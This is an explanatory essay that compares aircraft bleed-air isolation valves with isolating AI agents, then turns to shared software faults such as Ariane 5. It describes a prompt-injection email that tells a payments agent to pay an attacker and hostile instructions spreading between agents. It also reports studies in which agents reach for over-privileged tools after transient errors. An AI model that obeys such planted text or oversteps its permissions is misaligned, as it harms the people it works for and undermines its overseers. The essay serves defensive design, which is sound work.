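# Aircraft bleed-air isolation valves as a model for containing a faulty AI agent, and why shared software faults break the comparison

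## How a twin-engine aircraft keeps a bleed fault on one side

Engineers who run several AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks on their own) often give each agent its own credentials and close off the paths between agents, so a fault in one does not reach the others. A twin-engine airliner handles its compressed air in much the same way. Each engine feeds its own set of ducts, and a valve between the two sets stays shut in normal flight.

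A jet engine compresses air before burning fuel in it, and ports in the compressor let some of that air out, hot and under pressure, for use elsewhere in the aircraft. Pilots call this bleed air. Its most important use is to pressurise the cabin, but it also heats and cools the cabin, keeps ice off the wings and turns the engines over when they start. AOPA's *Bleed air basics*, an introduction for pilots, explains that a twin has one source of bleed air per engine, and that some have a third in the auxiliary power unit (APU), a small extra turbine. A single-engine aircraft can draw bleed air only from that engine, and emergency descents due to bleed trouble may be more likely in it.

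Each engine's bleed system forms a channel, a complete, separately supplied path that can do the job alone. Jolivet, Villain and Seguy (2012) confirm in *A320 Family / A330 Prevention and Handling of Dual Bleed Loss*, an article for Airbus crews and mechanics, that one engine's bleed system can supply all the bleed functions when the other is lost.

### From the compressor to the cabin

Scholz, in *Pneumatic (ATA 36)*, describes how the Airbus A321, a member of the A320 family, takes bleed air from its engines. Each engine has two taps, one at an intermediate compressor stage and one at a later stage, where the pressure is higher. The system normally uses the intermediate tap, because taking bleed air increases fuel use, and the lowest stage with enough pressure increases it least. When the engine turns slowly, especially at idle during descent, the intermediate stage cannot supply enough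 pressure, so the high-pressure valve opens. A check valve, which lets air through in only one direction, keeps the high-pressure air from flowing back into the intermediate tap.

The pressure regulating valve sits downstream of the point where the two taps join. It holds the air at about 44 psi and can also shut off the supply. If it fails to hold the pressure down, the overpressure valve closes.

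The air is still too hot to use, at up to 400 °C. It passes through the precooler, a heat exchanger that uses cooler air from the engine's fan, and leaves at about 200 °C. A fan air valve controls how much cooling air enters. Ducts then carry the bleed air to the air-conditioning units, which pilots call packs, and to the wing anti-ice system. On the A321 it also pressurises the hydraulic reservoirs and the drinking water.

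Each side of an A320 has its own bleed monitoring computer. According to The Wise Pilot's *Engine Bleed System*, each computer receives the pressure, temperature and valve positions on its side, controls the bleed valve electrically (air pressure moves the valve) and sends warnings to the cockpit display. Jolivet and colleagues describe the regulation of pressure and temperature as purely pneumatic, so the computer mostly supervises, though it can shut its channel down. The two sides keep their air separate, but their computers exchange information, and if one fails the other takes over most of its monitoring.

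### Why the valve stays shut

The isolation valve, which Airbus calls the crossbleed valve, sits in the duct that joins the left and right channels. It stays shut unless something opens it. According to Scholz, such valves are meant to keep essential functions going after a failure in the supply or in one of the systems that use the air.

If a duct in the left wing splits while the isolation valve is open, air from both engines flows towards the hole, where the pressure is lowest. The right-hand pack and the right wing's anti-ice lose pressure although nothing on the right is broken, and the right engine keeps pumping hot air into the damaged wing. With the valve shut, the right side holds its pressure, and the crew can stop the leak by shutting off the left engine's bleed.

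Hot air leaking from a bleed duct can damage the structure around it. ATR's *Pneumatic System* (1999), a manual page for the ATR 42 regional turboprop, describes a system that continuously monitors for overheating near the ducts to protect that structure. On the A320, AviationHunt's training notes describe two loops of heat sensors in each wing, with the crossbleed valve as the dividing line between left and right. Leak detection and isolation therefore divide the system at the same point, so a warning identifies the half that the crew has to shut off.

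Excess pressure spreads in the opposite direction, from the faulty side to the healthy one. If a regulating valve on the left sticks open and the overpressure valve does not close in time, the surge reaches the packs on the right unless the isolation valve is closed, which confines it to the ducts and packs on the left.

Joining the channels can cause trouble even when both sources are healthy. On the Boeing 737 MAX, the APU can feed the same ducts as the engines. According to the *737 MAX Flight Crew Operations Manual*, air from the APU may push one of the engine's bleed valves closed when the engines are at idle. A cockpit light comes on whenever the valve and switch positions could put back-pressure on the APU, and the crew must then keep the engines at idle.

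Pilots still have good reasons to open the isolation valve. An engine needs compressed air to start, and that air often has to come from the other side. The APU typically feeds one side of the duct, so its air reaches the other side only through the valve. When one engine's bleed fails in flight, opening the valve lets the other engine supply both packs and both wings.

That third use is risky because an open valve supplies the failed side but also exposes the good channel to the fault. Joining the sides restores the lost functions if a regulator has failed and the ducts are sound, but it feeds the leak if a duct has split. The crew therefore has to know what kind of fault it has before it opens the valve, and Jolivet and colleagues give leaks a separate procedure.

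### Four aircraft, four sets of rules

Manufacturers agree that the isolation valve should be shut in normal flight. They differ on what should open it and how much of that decision to leave to the crew.

AviationHunt's *B737 Bleed Air Control Panel* describes a Boeing 737 cockpit switch, marked OPEN, AUTO and CLOSE, that controls the isolation valve. In AUTO, the valve's position depends on four other switches, one for each engine's bleed and one for each pack. The valve is closed when all four are on and opens if any one is turned off. Because the logic uses switch positions and not duct pressure, the valve stays closed when an engine's bleed trips, or shuts itself down to protect the system, since that engine's bleed switch is still on.

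Pilots in a forum thread, *B737 Isolation valve AUTO position*, concluded that the valve opens later, when the crew follows the bleed-trip checklist and turns a pack switch off. One of them still did not understand why Boeing made the valve open when a pilot turns off a bleed switch. A forum is weak evidence for an aircraft's design, but the account fits the panel logic exactly.

The A320's AUTO setting ties the crossbleed valve to the APU. According to Fly Away Simulation, a website for flight simulator users and so a source to treat with some care, the valve opens when the crew selects APU bleed and closes when the APU's own bleed valve closes. A crew that loses one engine's bleed therefore cannot count on AUTO to join the two sides.

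SmartCockpit's *Bombardier Challenger 605* describes stricter rules for the isolation valve on that business jet. The cabin's bleed air comes unregulated from the tenth stage of each engine's compressor, and at full thrust it can reach 370 °C and 170 psi, nearly four times the pressure in the A321's ducts. The isolation valve opens automatically only during an engine start, and it closes automatically when a pack has too much pressure. Otherwise the crew must use the switch, and after a leak warning they must isolate the failed section manually.

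A spring also closes this valve whenever it loses electrical power or air pressure. The aircraft has a second bleed system, from the fourteenth stage, which keeps ice off the wings and engine cowls. The engine valves in that system spring open when they lose electrical power. Bombardier evidently thought that losing ice protection was worse than an uncommanded flow of hot air, and that joining the two cabin supplies by accident was worse than leaving them separate.

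ATR uses a spring too. In flight its crossfeed valve stays shut unless an electric current holds it open, so a dead circuit leaves the channels separate. On the ground the rule turns round, and the valve is always open except when both engines are running and the propeller brake is off. (The brake holds a propeller still while its engine runs, so that a parked aircraft can use that engine for air and power.)

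The spring is probably the most useful detail for anyone borrowing the design, because on the Challenger and the ATR it keeps the two sides separate without a computer, electricity or a decision. Separation on the 737 in AUTO depends on four switches being in the positions the crew thinks they are in.

### Two channels under one controller

A 2002 computer model of a two-engine bleed system is a useful contrast because it has no isolation valve. Air from each engine passes through a pressure regulator and a heat exchanger, then the two flows merge and feed the air conditioning. A single controller runs both regulators. It uses seven inputs: three pressures, the command signals to the two regulators and the angles of their valves. From these it calculates two commands, and none of the fourteen weights in the calculation is zero. A change on engine 2's side therefore always has some effect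 on the command to engine 1's regulator.

With both regulators healthy, the pressures settled within one second of a change in the target. The modellers then slowed one regulator by raising its time constant, roughly the time it takes to respond to a command, by 50%, from 0.176 to 0.264 seconds. They considered a change of 50 to 100% realistic for a worn part.

The whole loop became unstable. Two of its seven eigenvalues, which show whether a small disturbance dies away or grows, went from negative to positive, meaning growth. One regulator had become slow while the other was as good as new, and the controller could no longer steady either side. New weights calculated for the faulty regulator made the loop stable again, though it performed worse than before. This method requires knowing what the fault is and does not guarantee a stable result.

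This was a simplified linear simulation around one operating point, and no aircraft flew with it. The two channels affect each other through both the shared air and the shared controller. A valve where the flows merge would have cut the first path but not the second. The simulation cannot show how much of the instability came from each path, but it is a good reason to look for every path between two channels before calling them isolated.

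### Faults, failures and independence

A fault is a defect, and a failure is the loss of function that the defect causes. In that model, the slow regulator was the fault, and the failure was that the pressures did not settle. A fault can exist for a long time before it causes a failure. For example, a valve that has begun to stick may still move far enough to work.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, uses slightly different categories. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for manufacturers on how to show that a design is safe, defines a failure as any occurrence after which a part no longer works as intended. This includes a part that does the wrong thing as well as one that does nothing. Under the guidance, human errors, including design mistakes, may cause failures but do not count as failures themselves.

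Two channels can fail together through propagation or through a common-mode failure. In propagation, a fault's effects spread from one channel to another along a path that joins them, as when the split duct drains air from both engines through an open valve. In a common-mode failure, two or more channels fail in the same way because they share a defect or a trigger, and nothing passes between them. For example, if a mechanic fits the same wrong part to both engines, both bleed systems may fail on the same climb even if the isolation valve is shut throughout.

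The FAA uses the broader term "common cause". Some of its examples are physical, such as a burst pressure vessel, a local fire, fluid getting into equipment, or a faulty sensor that feeds several systems. Others don't depend on where things are on the aircraft, such as errors in requirements, design, manufacturing or maintenance. Walls and valves are a sensible way to contain a fire, but they do nothing about an error in the requirements.

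Independence is the condition that one channel's failure does not change the chance that the other fails. It matters because of a piece of arithmetic. The chance of losing both channels is always

P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first has failed).

If the channels are independent, the second factor is the ordinary chance that the second channel fails, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. Suppose, for illustration, that each channel fails once in 10,000 flights. Both then fail on the same flight once in 10,000 × 10,000 flights, or once in 100 million. A second channel of ordinary quality has made the system 10,000 times as reliable. That gain comes entirely from the second factor, so a shared cause that pushes the factor towards one can remove most of it.

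The calculation also depends on both channels working at takeoff. Airlines can dispatch an aircraft with certain items out of order, under a document called the master minimum equipment list, and Jolivet and colleagues mention this as one way the first bleed system can be unavailable. On a flight that departs with one bleed system out, the chance of ending up with no engine bleed is one in 10,000, however independent the channels are.

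Hidden failures have a similar effect if nobody checks for them, even when the channels share no defect. Suppose one channel's failure goes unnoticed for 100 flights on average. That channel will then be dead on about one flight in 100, and the other will fail on one in 10,000 of those. The aircraft loses both about once in a million flights, which is 100 times the rate found by simply multiplying the two channels' failure rates.

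### What the regulation asks

In the United States, the rule that covers all this for airliners is section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR 25.1309). Under the current text in the online edition (eCFR), every catastrophic failure condition must be extremely improbable and "must not result from a single failure". Hazardous failure conditions must be extremely remote, and major ones must be remote.

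The FAA assigns a probability per flight hour to each of these terms as an aid to judgement. Extremely improbable means on the order of one in a billion or less, extremely remote means one in ten million or less, and remote means one in 100,000 or less. A catastrophic condition is one that would cause multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

Losing both channels once in 100 million two-hour flights is a rate of five in a billion per flight hour. Even if the channels were perfectly independent, that would miss the standard for a catastrophic condition, including the factor of about three either way that the FAA allows at this level. It is not clear that a bleed system has to meet that standard, since losing both channels tends to end in a turn-back, or in an emergency descent and a diversion.

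The ban on single failures applies regardless of probability. A manufacturer must assume that any one part can fail on any flight and show that the result would not be catastrophic. The ban is so strict because the FAA counts several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. The loss of two bleed channels is therefore a single failure if they fail for the same reason, or if they might have and the manufacturer cannot show otherwise.

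The rule has also dealt with hidden failures since 26 September 2024, when the FAA's final rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) rewrote the section. That final rule explains that the earlier regulations did not prevent the approval of an aircraft with a latent failure (one that nobody detects when it happens) that could combine with a second failure to cause a catastrophe. Where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and either could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must now show that further protection is impractical, that the chance of a second failure after the first is remote, and that the probabilities of the hidden failures add up to no more than one in 1,000. Under that last limit, a channel that fails once in 10,000 flights could stay broken and unnoticed for about ten flights, compared with the hundred in the example above.

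For failure conditions classed only as major, the FAA usually considers the analysis of a redundant system complete if it shows that the channels are isolated from each other and that each is satisfactorily reliable. For complex systems, it may want further analysis of whether the redundancy "actually exists". The FAA's list of fail-safe design principles also treats isolation and proven reliability separately. Isolation is meant to keep the failure of one system from causing the failure of another, while proven reliability is meant to make several independent failures unlikely on the same flight. The FAA adds that a single principle from the list is seldom adequate by itself.

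A twin-engine bleed system therefore relies on the valve to stop a fault from spreading and on the second channel to be working when the first one fails. An engineer can check the valve on a test bench by shutting it, causing a fault on the left side and measuring the pressure on the right. Testing the valve does not show whether the second channel will be working, because that depends on what the two channels have in common. For that, engineers have to look at the channels' service record, and double bleed losses have been frequent enough for Airbus to write a standard procedure for them.

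## The case for keeping AI agents apart by default

Suppose a company runs two AI agents. The inbox agent reads mail from suppliers, and the payments agent pays their invoices from the company's bank account. A stranger sends an email that looks like an invoice but contains an instruction for any AI system to pay a new account. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, with no reliable marker separating them.

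If one agent handled both email and payments, an instruction in a stranger's email would reach a program that can move money. With two agents, it reaches a program that can only read email, and the damage stops there as long as nothing connects the two. Supporters of containment want agents kept apart by default, with a stated reason for every connection, much as the isolation valve stays shut until something opens it.

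### Rules written for shared computers

The rules behind keeping AI agents apart by default date from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder published *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They wrote for people whose programs ran side by side on one large machine. Nobody knew how to build such a system without flaws, so the paper offered eight design principles that tend to make the flaws fewer and less serious. Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, reprints the paper's central pages for a university security course.

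Under least privilege, the best known of these principles, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is meant to limit the damage from accidents and errors as well as attacks. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless someone has granted it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to shut out someone who should have access and who soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in, which may go unnoticed in normal use. The same reasoning supports using springs to close the Challenger and ATR valves.

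The principle of least common mechanism is to share as little machinery between users as possible, because every shared mechanism is a potential path for information. The single controller in the 2002 bleed simulation was such a path. Two agents that never exchange messages may still pass information through a shared memory store.

### Why security engineers apply them to agents

An ordinary phone app has a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. An agent needs different permissions depending on what the user asks it to do. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. Within the user's account, the agent needs access only to that page and its comment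 box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions it needs change, and by then the agent may have read text from strangers.

Engineers prefer to put the limit on an agent in ordinary software outside the model, which gives the same answer every time. Training the model to refuse bad instructions would be simpler, but it only makes refusal probable. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that when a check works 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. If each hostile email had an independent 1% chance of success, a stranger who sent 100 of them would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

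Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare AI agents to shared computers in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*. They treat the language model as an untrusted user, the program that runs it as the operating system's kernel, and its tools as the requests a user's program makes to the kernel. They examined four popular open-source agents that run on the user's own machine. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context, the text the model works from. All four also enforced file permissions at the same privilege level as the code that handles incoming text, so anyone who took over that code could get at the permissions too.

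### Matching the parts

The bleed system maps onto the example company fairly neatly.

| On the aircraft | Between AI agents | In the example company |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | An agent with its own credentials | The inbox agent; the payments agent |
| Duct joining the channels | A message, or a file, queue or memory that both agents can reach | The list of invoices to pay |
| Closed isolation valve | A denied permission | The inbox agent cannot call the bank |
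| Whatever moves the valve | A service outside the agents that grants permissions and checks requests | The company's credential service |
| Split duct or pressure surge | A hostile instruction or a false belief | The stranger's email; a misread amount |

The fourth row needs the most care because an agent that has read a hostile email can ask for more access and give a plausible reason, whereas a split duct has no way to persuade the crew to open the valve. The service that grants access must therefore use facts the agent does not control, such as which employee started the task and what that employee asked for.

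### How engineers build the separation

*Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, 2026) describes a platform that does much of this with standard parts. When a message arrives for an agent, the platform starts a new container, an isolated environment with its own files and running processes. Each of the agent's tools runs in its own container beside the agent's. The agent can call a tool over a local network connection, but neither the agent nor the other tools can look inside that tool's container.

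The platform puts each password or key only in the container that needs it, which is usually a tool's container and never the one that runs the model. The bank credentials would be in the payment tool's container. A hostile instruction could not make the payments agent reveal them, because the agent would not have them.

Each agent also receives its own digital certificate when it starts, which a gateway uses to identify the agent behind every request. Policies let the agent reach only the services on its list. By default, the platform stops the containers and deletes the agent's network identity after five idle minutes. But the agent's saved files and conversation history survive, so a hostile instruction stored there would still be present at the next start. Benkovich and Valkov work for the company that makes the platform, and their paper describes the design without testing it against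 attacks.

Keeping the password away from the model prevents theft, but the payments agent can still misuse the password by asking the payment tool to send money, because the tool will use it on the agent's behalf. Something therefore has to check each request as well. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, argue that this check belongs at the moment an agent calls a tool. A valid credential identifies the agent but doesn't show that the person who set the task authorised this particular payment. The review also notes that an inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

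CaMeL, a design from 2025, goes further and keeps untrusted text away from the component that chooses the actions. Christodorescu and colleagues group it with a similar design, FIDES. In both, the agent first writes a short program for the whole task, and other software can check where data would flow before the program runs. In CaMeL, the model writes the program from the user's request, without seeing the untrusted text. For the example company, the program might find today's invoices, take the supplier number and amount from each, look up the supplier's account in the company's own register, and pay. The stranger's email could still supply a false amount but could not add a step to the program.

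These designs depend on tools with a clear meaning, such as "pay this supplier". An agent that works by clicking and typing on web pages has no such tools, and a rule about individual clicks would be useless. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system, ceLLMate, that avoids this problem by checking the messages the browser sends to the website. A harder problem is that agents sometimes should change their plans because of what they read. An agent summarising one GitLab issue may find that the issue depends on another and reasonably decide to summarise both, but a plan fixed in advance would rule that out.

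### Permissions for one task at a time

Companies usually give employees permissions by role because setting them up for every task would take too long. An AI agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions that task needs. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) measured how much authority role-based and task-based permissions each remove.

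The test used 600 synthetic office tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task's label listed which of fifteen permissions it needed, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan gave the four riskiest permissions 3 points each, eight others 2 points each and the remaining three 1 point each, so an agent holding all fifteen had 31 points of exposure.

Limiting permissions by department removed 8.65 of those points on average, or 27.9%. Noyan then added a classifier, a small language model that predicts from the task description which permissions the task needs. Noyan trained it on 500 of the tasks, and the results come from the other 100. When agents received only the permissions that both the department limit and the classifier allowed, the reduction rose to 84.4%.

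Almost all of that came from the classifier, which removed 84.2% on its own. The department limits added the last 0.2 points by removing permissions that two of the tasks needed. The measure counts every removal as a gain, even a mistaken one, so it is meaningful only alongside the number of tasks that lost permissions they needed. The classifier alone removed needed permissions from 21% of tasks, and adding the department limits raised this to 23%.

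Noyan decided beforehand that a practical system should leave fewer than 10% of tasks without all the permissions they need, with an average precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks need. No setting of the classifier met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, left only 11% of tasks short of permissions at its standard setting, but it granted more unnecessary authority than the classifier did.

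Starting from all fifteen permissions also inflates the headline figure, since many companies already limit access by role. Measured against those limits, the classifier still removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure. Afterward, an agent kept about 4.9 points of authority on average, only about half a point more than the task needed. That is a strong result for a model small enough to run on the company's own machines, but the classifier just as clearly blocked work.

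Noyan also tried fixed rules against dangerous pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and emailing outsiders. When the classifier was working, these rules did not reduce exposure any further. Without it, they cut the exposure of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6% and blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. In 56 of the 57 blocked tasks, the agent did not need both of the forbidden permissions and held them only because its department did.

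Every task in the test was legitimate, so the results do not show how well the limits work under attack. The classifier chooses permissions before the agent opens any mail, so the stranger's email should not affect the choice if an employee wrote the task description. But Noyan warns that the classifier will grant too many permissions if an attacker can alter the description.

### Agents pick stronger tools than they need

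Limits outside the agent would matter less if agents reliably chose the weakest tool that could do the job. But *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites evidence that 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases.

The figure comes from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), which used 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario had a task and six tools, any of which could complete the task. Three were ordinary tools and three had more authority than the task needed. In one scenario, an agent could change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the employee database. Ordinary tools returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection, when the agent first tried them. The agent had five turns, and a scenario counted as over-privileged if the agent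 used a stronger tool while an ordinary one was still untried.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did this in 64.9% of scenarios, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Newer models have since replaced several of the eleven, so the exact rates may already be out of date, but the effect of errors is probably more lasting. GPT-5.2 used a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 it did so after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two. These results suggest that the payments agent is most likely to try an administrator's override when a bank's website times out, which is a common event.

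Agents choose over-privileged tools somewhat less often when told how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran the scenarios on eight models with a note on each tool giving its level of privilege and a cost from 1 to 10. Over-privileged choices fell by up to 19.3 percentage points. Notes of the same length about response times had no such effect, so the content of the privilege notes caused the drop.

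On most models, however, the notes mainly delayed the agent's use of the stronger tool until every ordinary tool had failed once, even though each would have worked on a second try. Adding an instruction to prefer low privilege helped more. With the best combination of model and prompt, the agent completed 51.1% of scenarios without any stronger tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, it used a stronger tool or did not finish. Parkinson and colleagues therefore recommend the notes as an easy addition to enforced limits. The company can enforce such a limit by never giving the payments agent the override.

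### How a fault gets from one agent to another

A fault can spread without an attacker. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors in 95 failed runs of agent systems from where they entered to where they became visible. The median distance was five recorded hops. The error stayed within one part of the system in 10 runs, crossed two parts in 42 and crossed three or more in 43. Commonly, an agent forms a wrong belief and sends it to another agent, which acts on it. In the example company, the inbox agent might misread an invoice for €1,500 as €15,000 and put the wrong figure on the list, and the payments agent would then pay it.

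Many of these errors looked avoidable. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents did not use it. Some kinds of error also travelled further than others. In one subset of the runs, made-up facts surfaced after a median of 5 steps and misread observations after 8.5, although the second figure rests on only ten cases. The study traces how errors spread, but it included only failed runs, so it cannot measure how often agents stop them.

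Hostile instructions can take the same route. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews several experiments on this. In one, called Agent Smith, researchers placed a doctored image in the memory of a single agent in a simulated population, and it spread as the agents interacted in pairs. Another, Prompt Infection, used text that copies itself from one agent to the next. A third, Multi-Agent Security Tax, tracked malicious instructions through several transfers between agents and found that defences that reduce the spread can also make the agents worse at working together.

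Testing each agent alone would not predict how the whole system will respond to an error. According to *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), later agents can transform the error before the system combines their work. An inbox agent that misreads one amount in fifty is a serious problem if the payments agent accepts the list as is, but a small one if the payments agent checks each amount against the purchase order.

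### Agents need the duct open

The main objection to the comparison is that the company's agents do different parts of one job, whereas an aircraft can fly normally with its isolation valve closed because each side has its own engine. The payments agent needs invoice details from the inbox agent. Saltzer and Schroeder define complete isolation as a system in which no information or control can flow between compartments. Under that rule, the payments agent couldn't get those details and no supplier would be paid.

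The text that passes between agents can also carry the fault. A message that contains an invoice number may also contain the stranger's instruction. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) proposes that agents treat each other's messages as limited pieces of input, and never as commands to follow without checking. This is difficult to guarantee when the messages are ordinary prose, especially as agents forward them, summarise them and store them in shared memory.

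Checking each permission separately does not solve this. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a rule that an agent session may have at most two of three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a channel that sends information out or changes something. Splitting the company's work satisfies the rule, because the inbox agent has untrusted input and sensitive data, while the payments agent has sensitive data and the power to pay. But the list of invoices connects the two agents, which brings all three properties together again. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa make an agent's helpers inherit its restrictions, but they accept that the proposal's labels cannot follow data to an unrelated agent.

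*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) turns this into a method for auditing a whole company. The method defines an agent's reach as everything it can do itself plus everything that can be done by the agents it can influence. One agent can influence another if the two can exchange messages, or if the first can write to something the second reads. By this measure, the inbox agent's reach includes making payments, although its own permissions don't include them.

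Most agents in a large company can influence some other agent, so Parisel ranks the links by how far apart the agents' powers lie. The method draws the company as a tree, with the whole company at depth 0 and smaller units below it. For actions on two different resources, the distance is

d = F × 2^−(2D + 1),

where D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F runs from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive. Suppose the supplier inbox belongs to one main division and the bank account to another, so that only the whole company contains both. Then D is 0, and with F at 1.75, the value Parisel gives to wire transfers, the distance is 0.875. Two equally sensitive resources inside one small finance team, at depth 3, would be only about 0.014 apart.

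The company chooses a threshold and reviews every link above it. In Parisel's worked example the threshold is about 0.22, the distance between finance and engineering, so the company would review the link between the inbox agent and the payments agent. A person must then explicitly allow or remove the link, which applies the normally closed rule to pairs of agents. Parisel also limits any single agent's total reach and searches for chains in which one agent can influence another that approves its access.

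The method is deliberately cautious. A link means only that influence is possible, not that an instruction has ever travelled along it or that the second agent would obey. The method also assumes that someone has correctly recorded every shared file and message path. Surapani and colleagues still list limits on combined permissions among the field's main unsolved problems, so Parisel's method is better seen as a way to find risky links than to make them safe.

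### Narrowing the opening

Supporters of containment reply that the company can still let the agents communicate if it requires typed messages, which have fixed fields and no room for prose. The inbox agent would send a supplier number, an invoice number, an amount and a due date. Software outside both agents would reject a message with anything else in it and would take the supplier's bank account from the company's register. The message has no field for the stranger's instruction or the new account number, so neither reaches the payments agent.

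The fields also leave out some useful information. For example, a supplier may write that half the delivery arrived damaged and that the company should pay only for the rest. The company can add fields for such cases, but each one makes it easier for something harmful to get through, so unusual invoices will probably go to an employee.

The company can also make the flow one-way, so that the inbox agent sends messages but receives none. This protects the inbox agent from faults on the payments side. Parisel treats even one-way delegation as a two-way link, because influence can come back in returned results, files or tool outputs. In a strict version, the payments agent would therefore send back nothing, or only a code for paid or refused. It then could not ask whether an odd amount is correct.

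The company can require approval for steps with serious consequences, such as making a large payment or adding a new supplier. This follows another of the 1975 principles, separation of privilege, under which a lock needs two keys held by different people. The approver should be a person or a fixed rule, since a second AI model may share the agent's faults.

Human approval also has limits. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were no doubt harmless, but a person who nearly always clicks yes is a weak check. They suggest asking users less often and grouping the requests. In their illustrative simulation, a hijacked agent tries to open one private code repository after another, and the owner sees a single request covering 22 of them. They also want the service that issues credentials to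 explain the request, because a hostile instruction could shape the agent's account of why it needs access.

These measures work best against instructions, which need a field that accepts text. They work less well against wrong numbers, which fit in the amount field. If the inbox agent reads €1,500 as €15,000, its message is valid and flows in the permitted direction, and the payment may be too small to need approval. The payments agent can still catch the mistake by comparing the invoice with the purchase order, unless it misreads the figure in the same way.

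## The case that copies of the same software fail together

The payments agent may well misread the invoice in the same way if it runs on the same model as the inbox agent. Tighter permissions would not help, because the error does not have to pass from one agent to the other. Both agents could separately misread the same blurred scan as €15,000.

Mechanical parts often fail because they wear, corrode or crack, and two valves from one factory rarely do so at the same moment. Software does not wear out, so a program that fails today usually contained the defect when its programmers finished it, and it fails because an input has reached that defect. Every replica, or identical copy, has the same defect. The strongest argument against relying on isolation is that if all the replicas receive that input, they all fail, even with no path between them.

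### A rocket with an identical spare

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996. It carried two inertial reference systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out which way a rocket is pointing and how it is moving. The two systems had identical hardware and software. One sent data to the main computer while the other ran beside it as a backup.

The European Space Agency's press release *Ariane 501 presentation of Inquiry Board report* (1996) describes the official inquiry's findings. The flight was normal until 36 seconds after the main engine's ignition sequence began. Then both units failed, the nozzles swung to an extreme position and the rocket veered off course. It began to break up, which triggered its self-destruct system.

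The inquiry board traced both failures to one conversion between number formats. Each unit calculated a 64-bit value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Engineers had written the software for Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and the value became too large to convert. The programmers had protected four of seven such conversions against this error. They left the other three unprotected to save processor time, because they believed those values could never grow so large, which was true on Ariane 4.

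The software then reported a failure and shut down the processor, as its specification required. The backup unit shut down first. The active unit shut down one data cycle later, about 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to.

The rocket did not need the calculation at that point. According to BTW Media's summary of the inquiry, the calculation was part of a function that aligned the unit before launch, and it kept running during the flight because of a timing requirement left over from Ariane 4. Engineers had also omitted the new rocket's trajectory from the unit's specification, and they tested the whole control system with simulated outputs instead of the real units. A realistic test of one unit could have exposed the defect in both.

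Shutting down a unit after any error is sensible if the cause is a broken circuit, because the other unit's circuits are probably fine. The inquiry board attributed the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. When a software defect caused an error in an unnecessary calculation, the same rule shut down both units.

A barrier between the two units would not have saved the rocket, because neither had affected the other. A fault did spread from the active unit to the main computer, which treated the unit's diagnostic data as flight data. Blocking that data might have prevented the violent turn, but the rocket would still have had no reliable information about its direction.

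### One flight plan stops two computers

On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both of the computers that prepared flight plans for the UK's air traffic controllers. NATS, which runs most UK air traffic control, investigated the failure. The Civil Aviation Authority, the UK's aviation regulator, also appointed a panel, which published the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure*.

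The plan was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly through UK airspace. It was valid, but it contained two places with the code DVL, Devils Lake in North Dakota and Deauville in France. The software had to extract the UK part of the route. It found where the aircraft would enter UK airspace, but when it looked for the exit, it matched the code to Devils Lake instead of Deauville, so the route appeared to leave the UK before reaching it.

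The software could not process this, so it stopped. NATS had designed it to do so because wrong information on a controller's screen could be more dangerous than none. Computer Weekly's *Final report on Nats calls for improvements to contingency process* explains that the backup was meant to take over seamlessly. It took over, received the same flight plan, applied the same logic and stopped too. Both computers were down less than 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

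Controllers could still separate aircraft safely, but staff had to enter flight plans by hand, and NATS restricted the number of flights. The failure affected about 700,000 passengers, including 300,000 whose flights were cancelled, according to Aviation News' *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report*.

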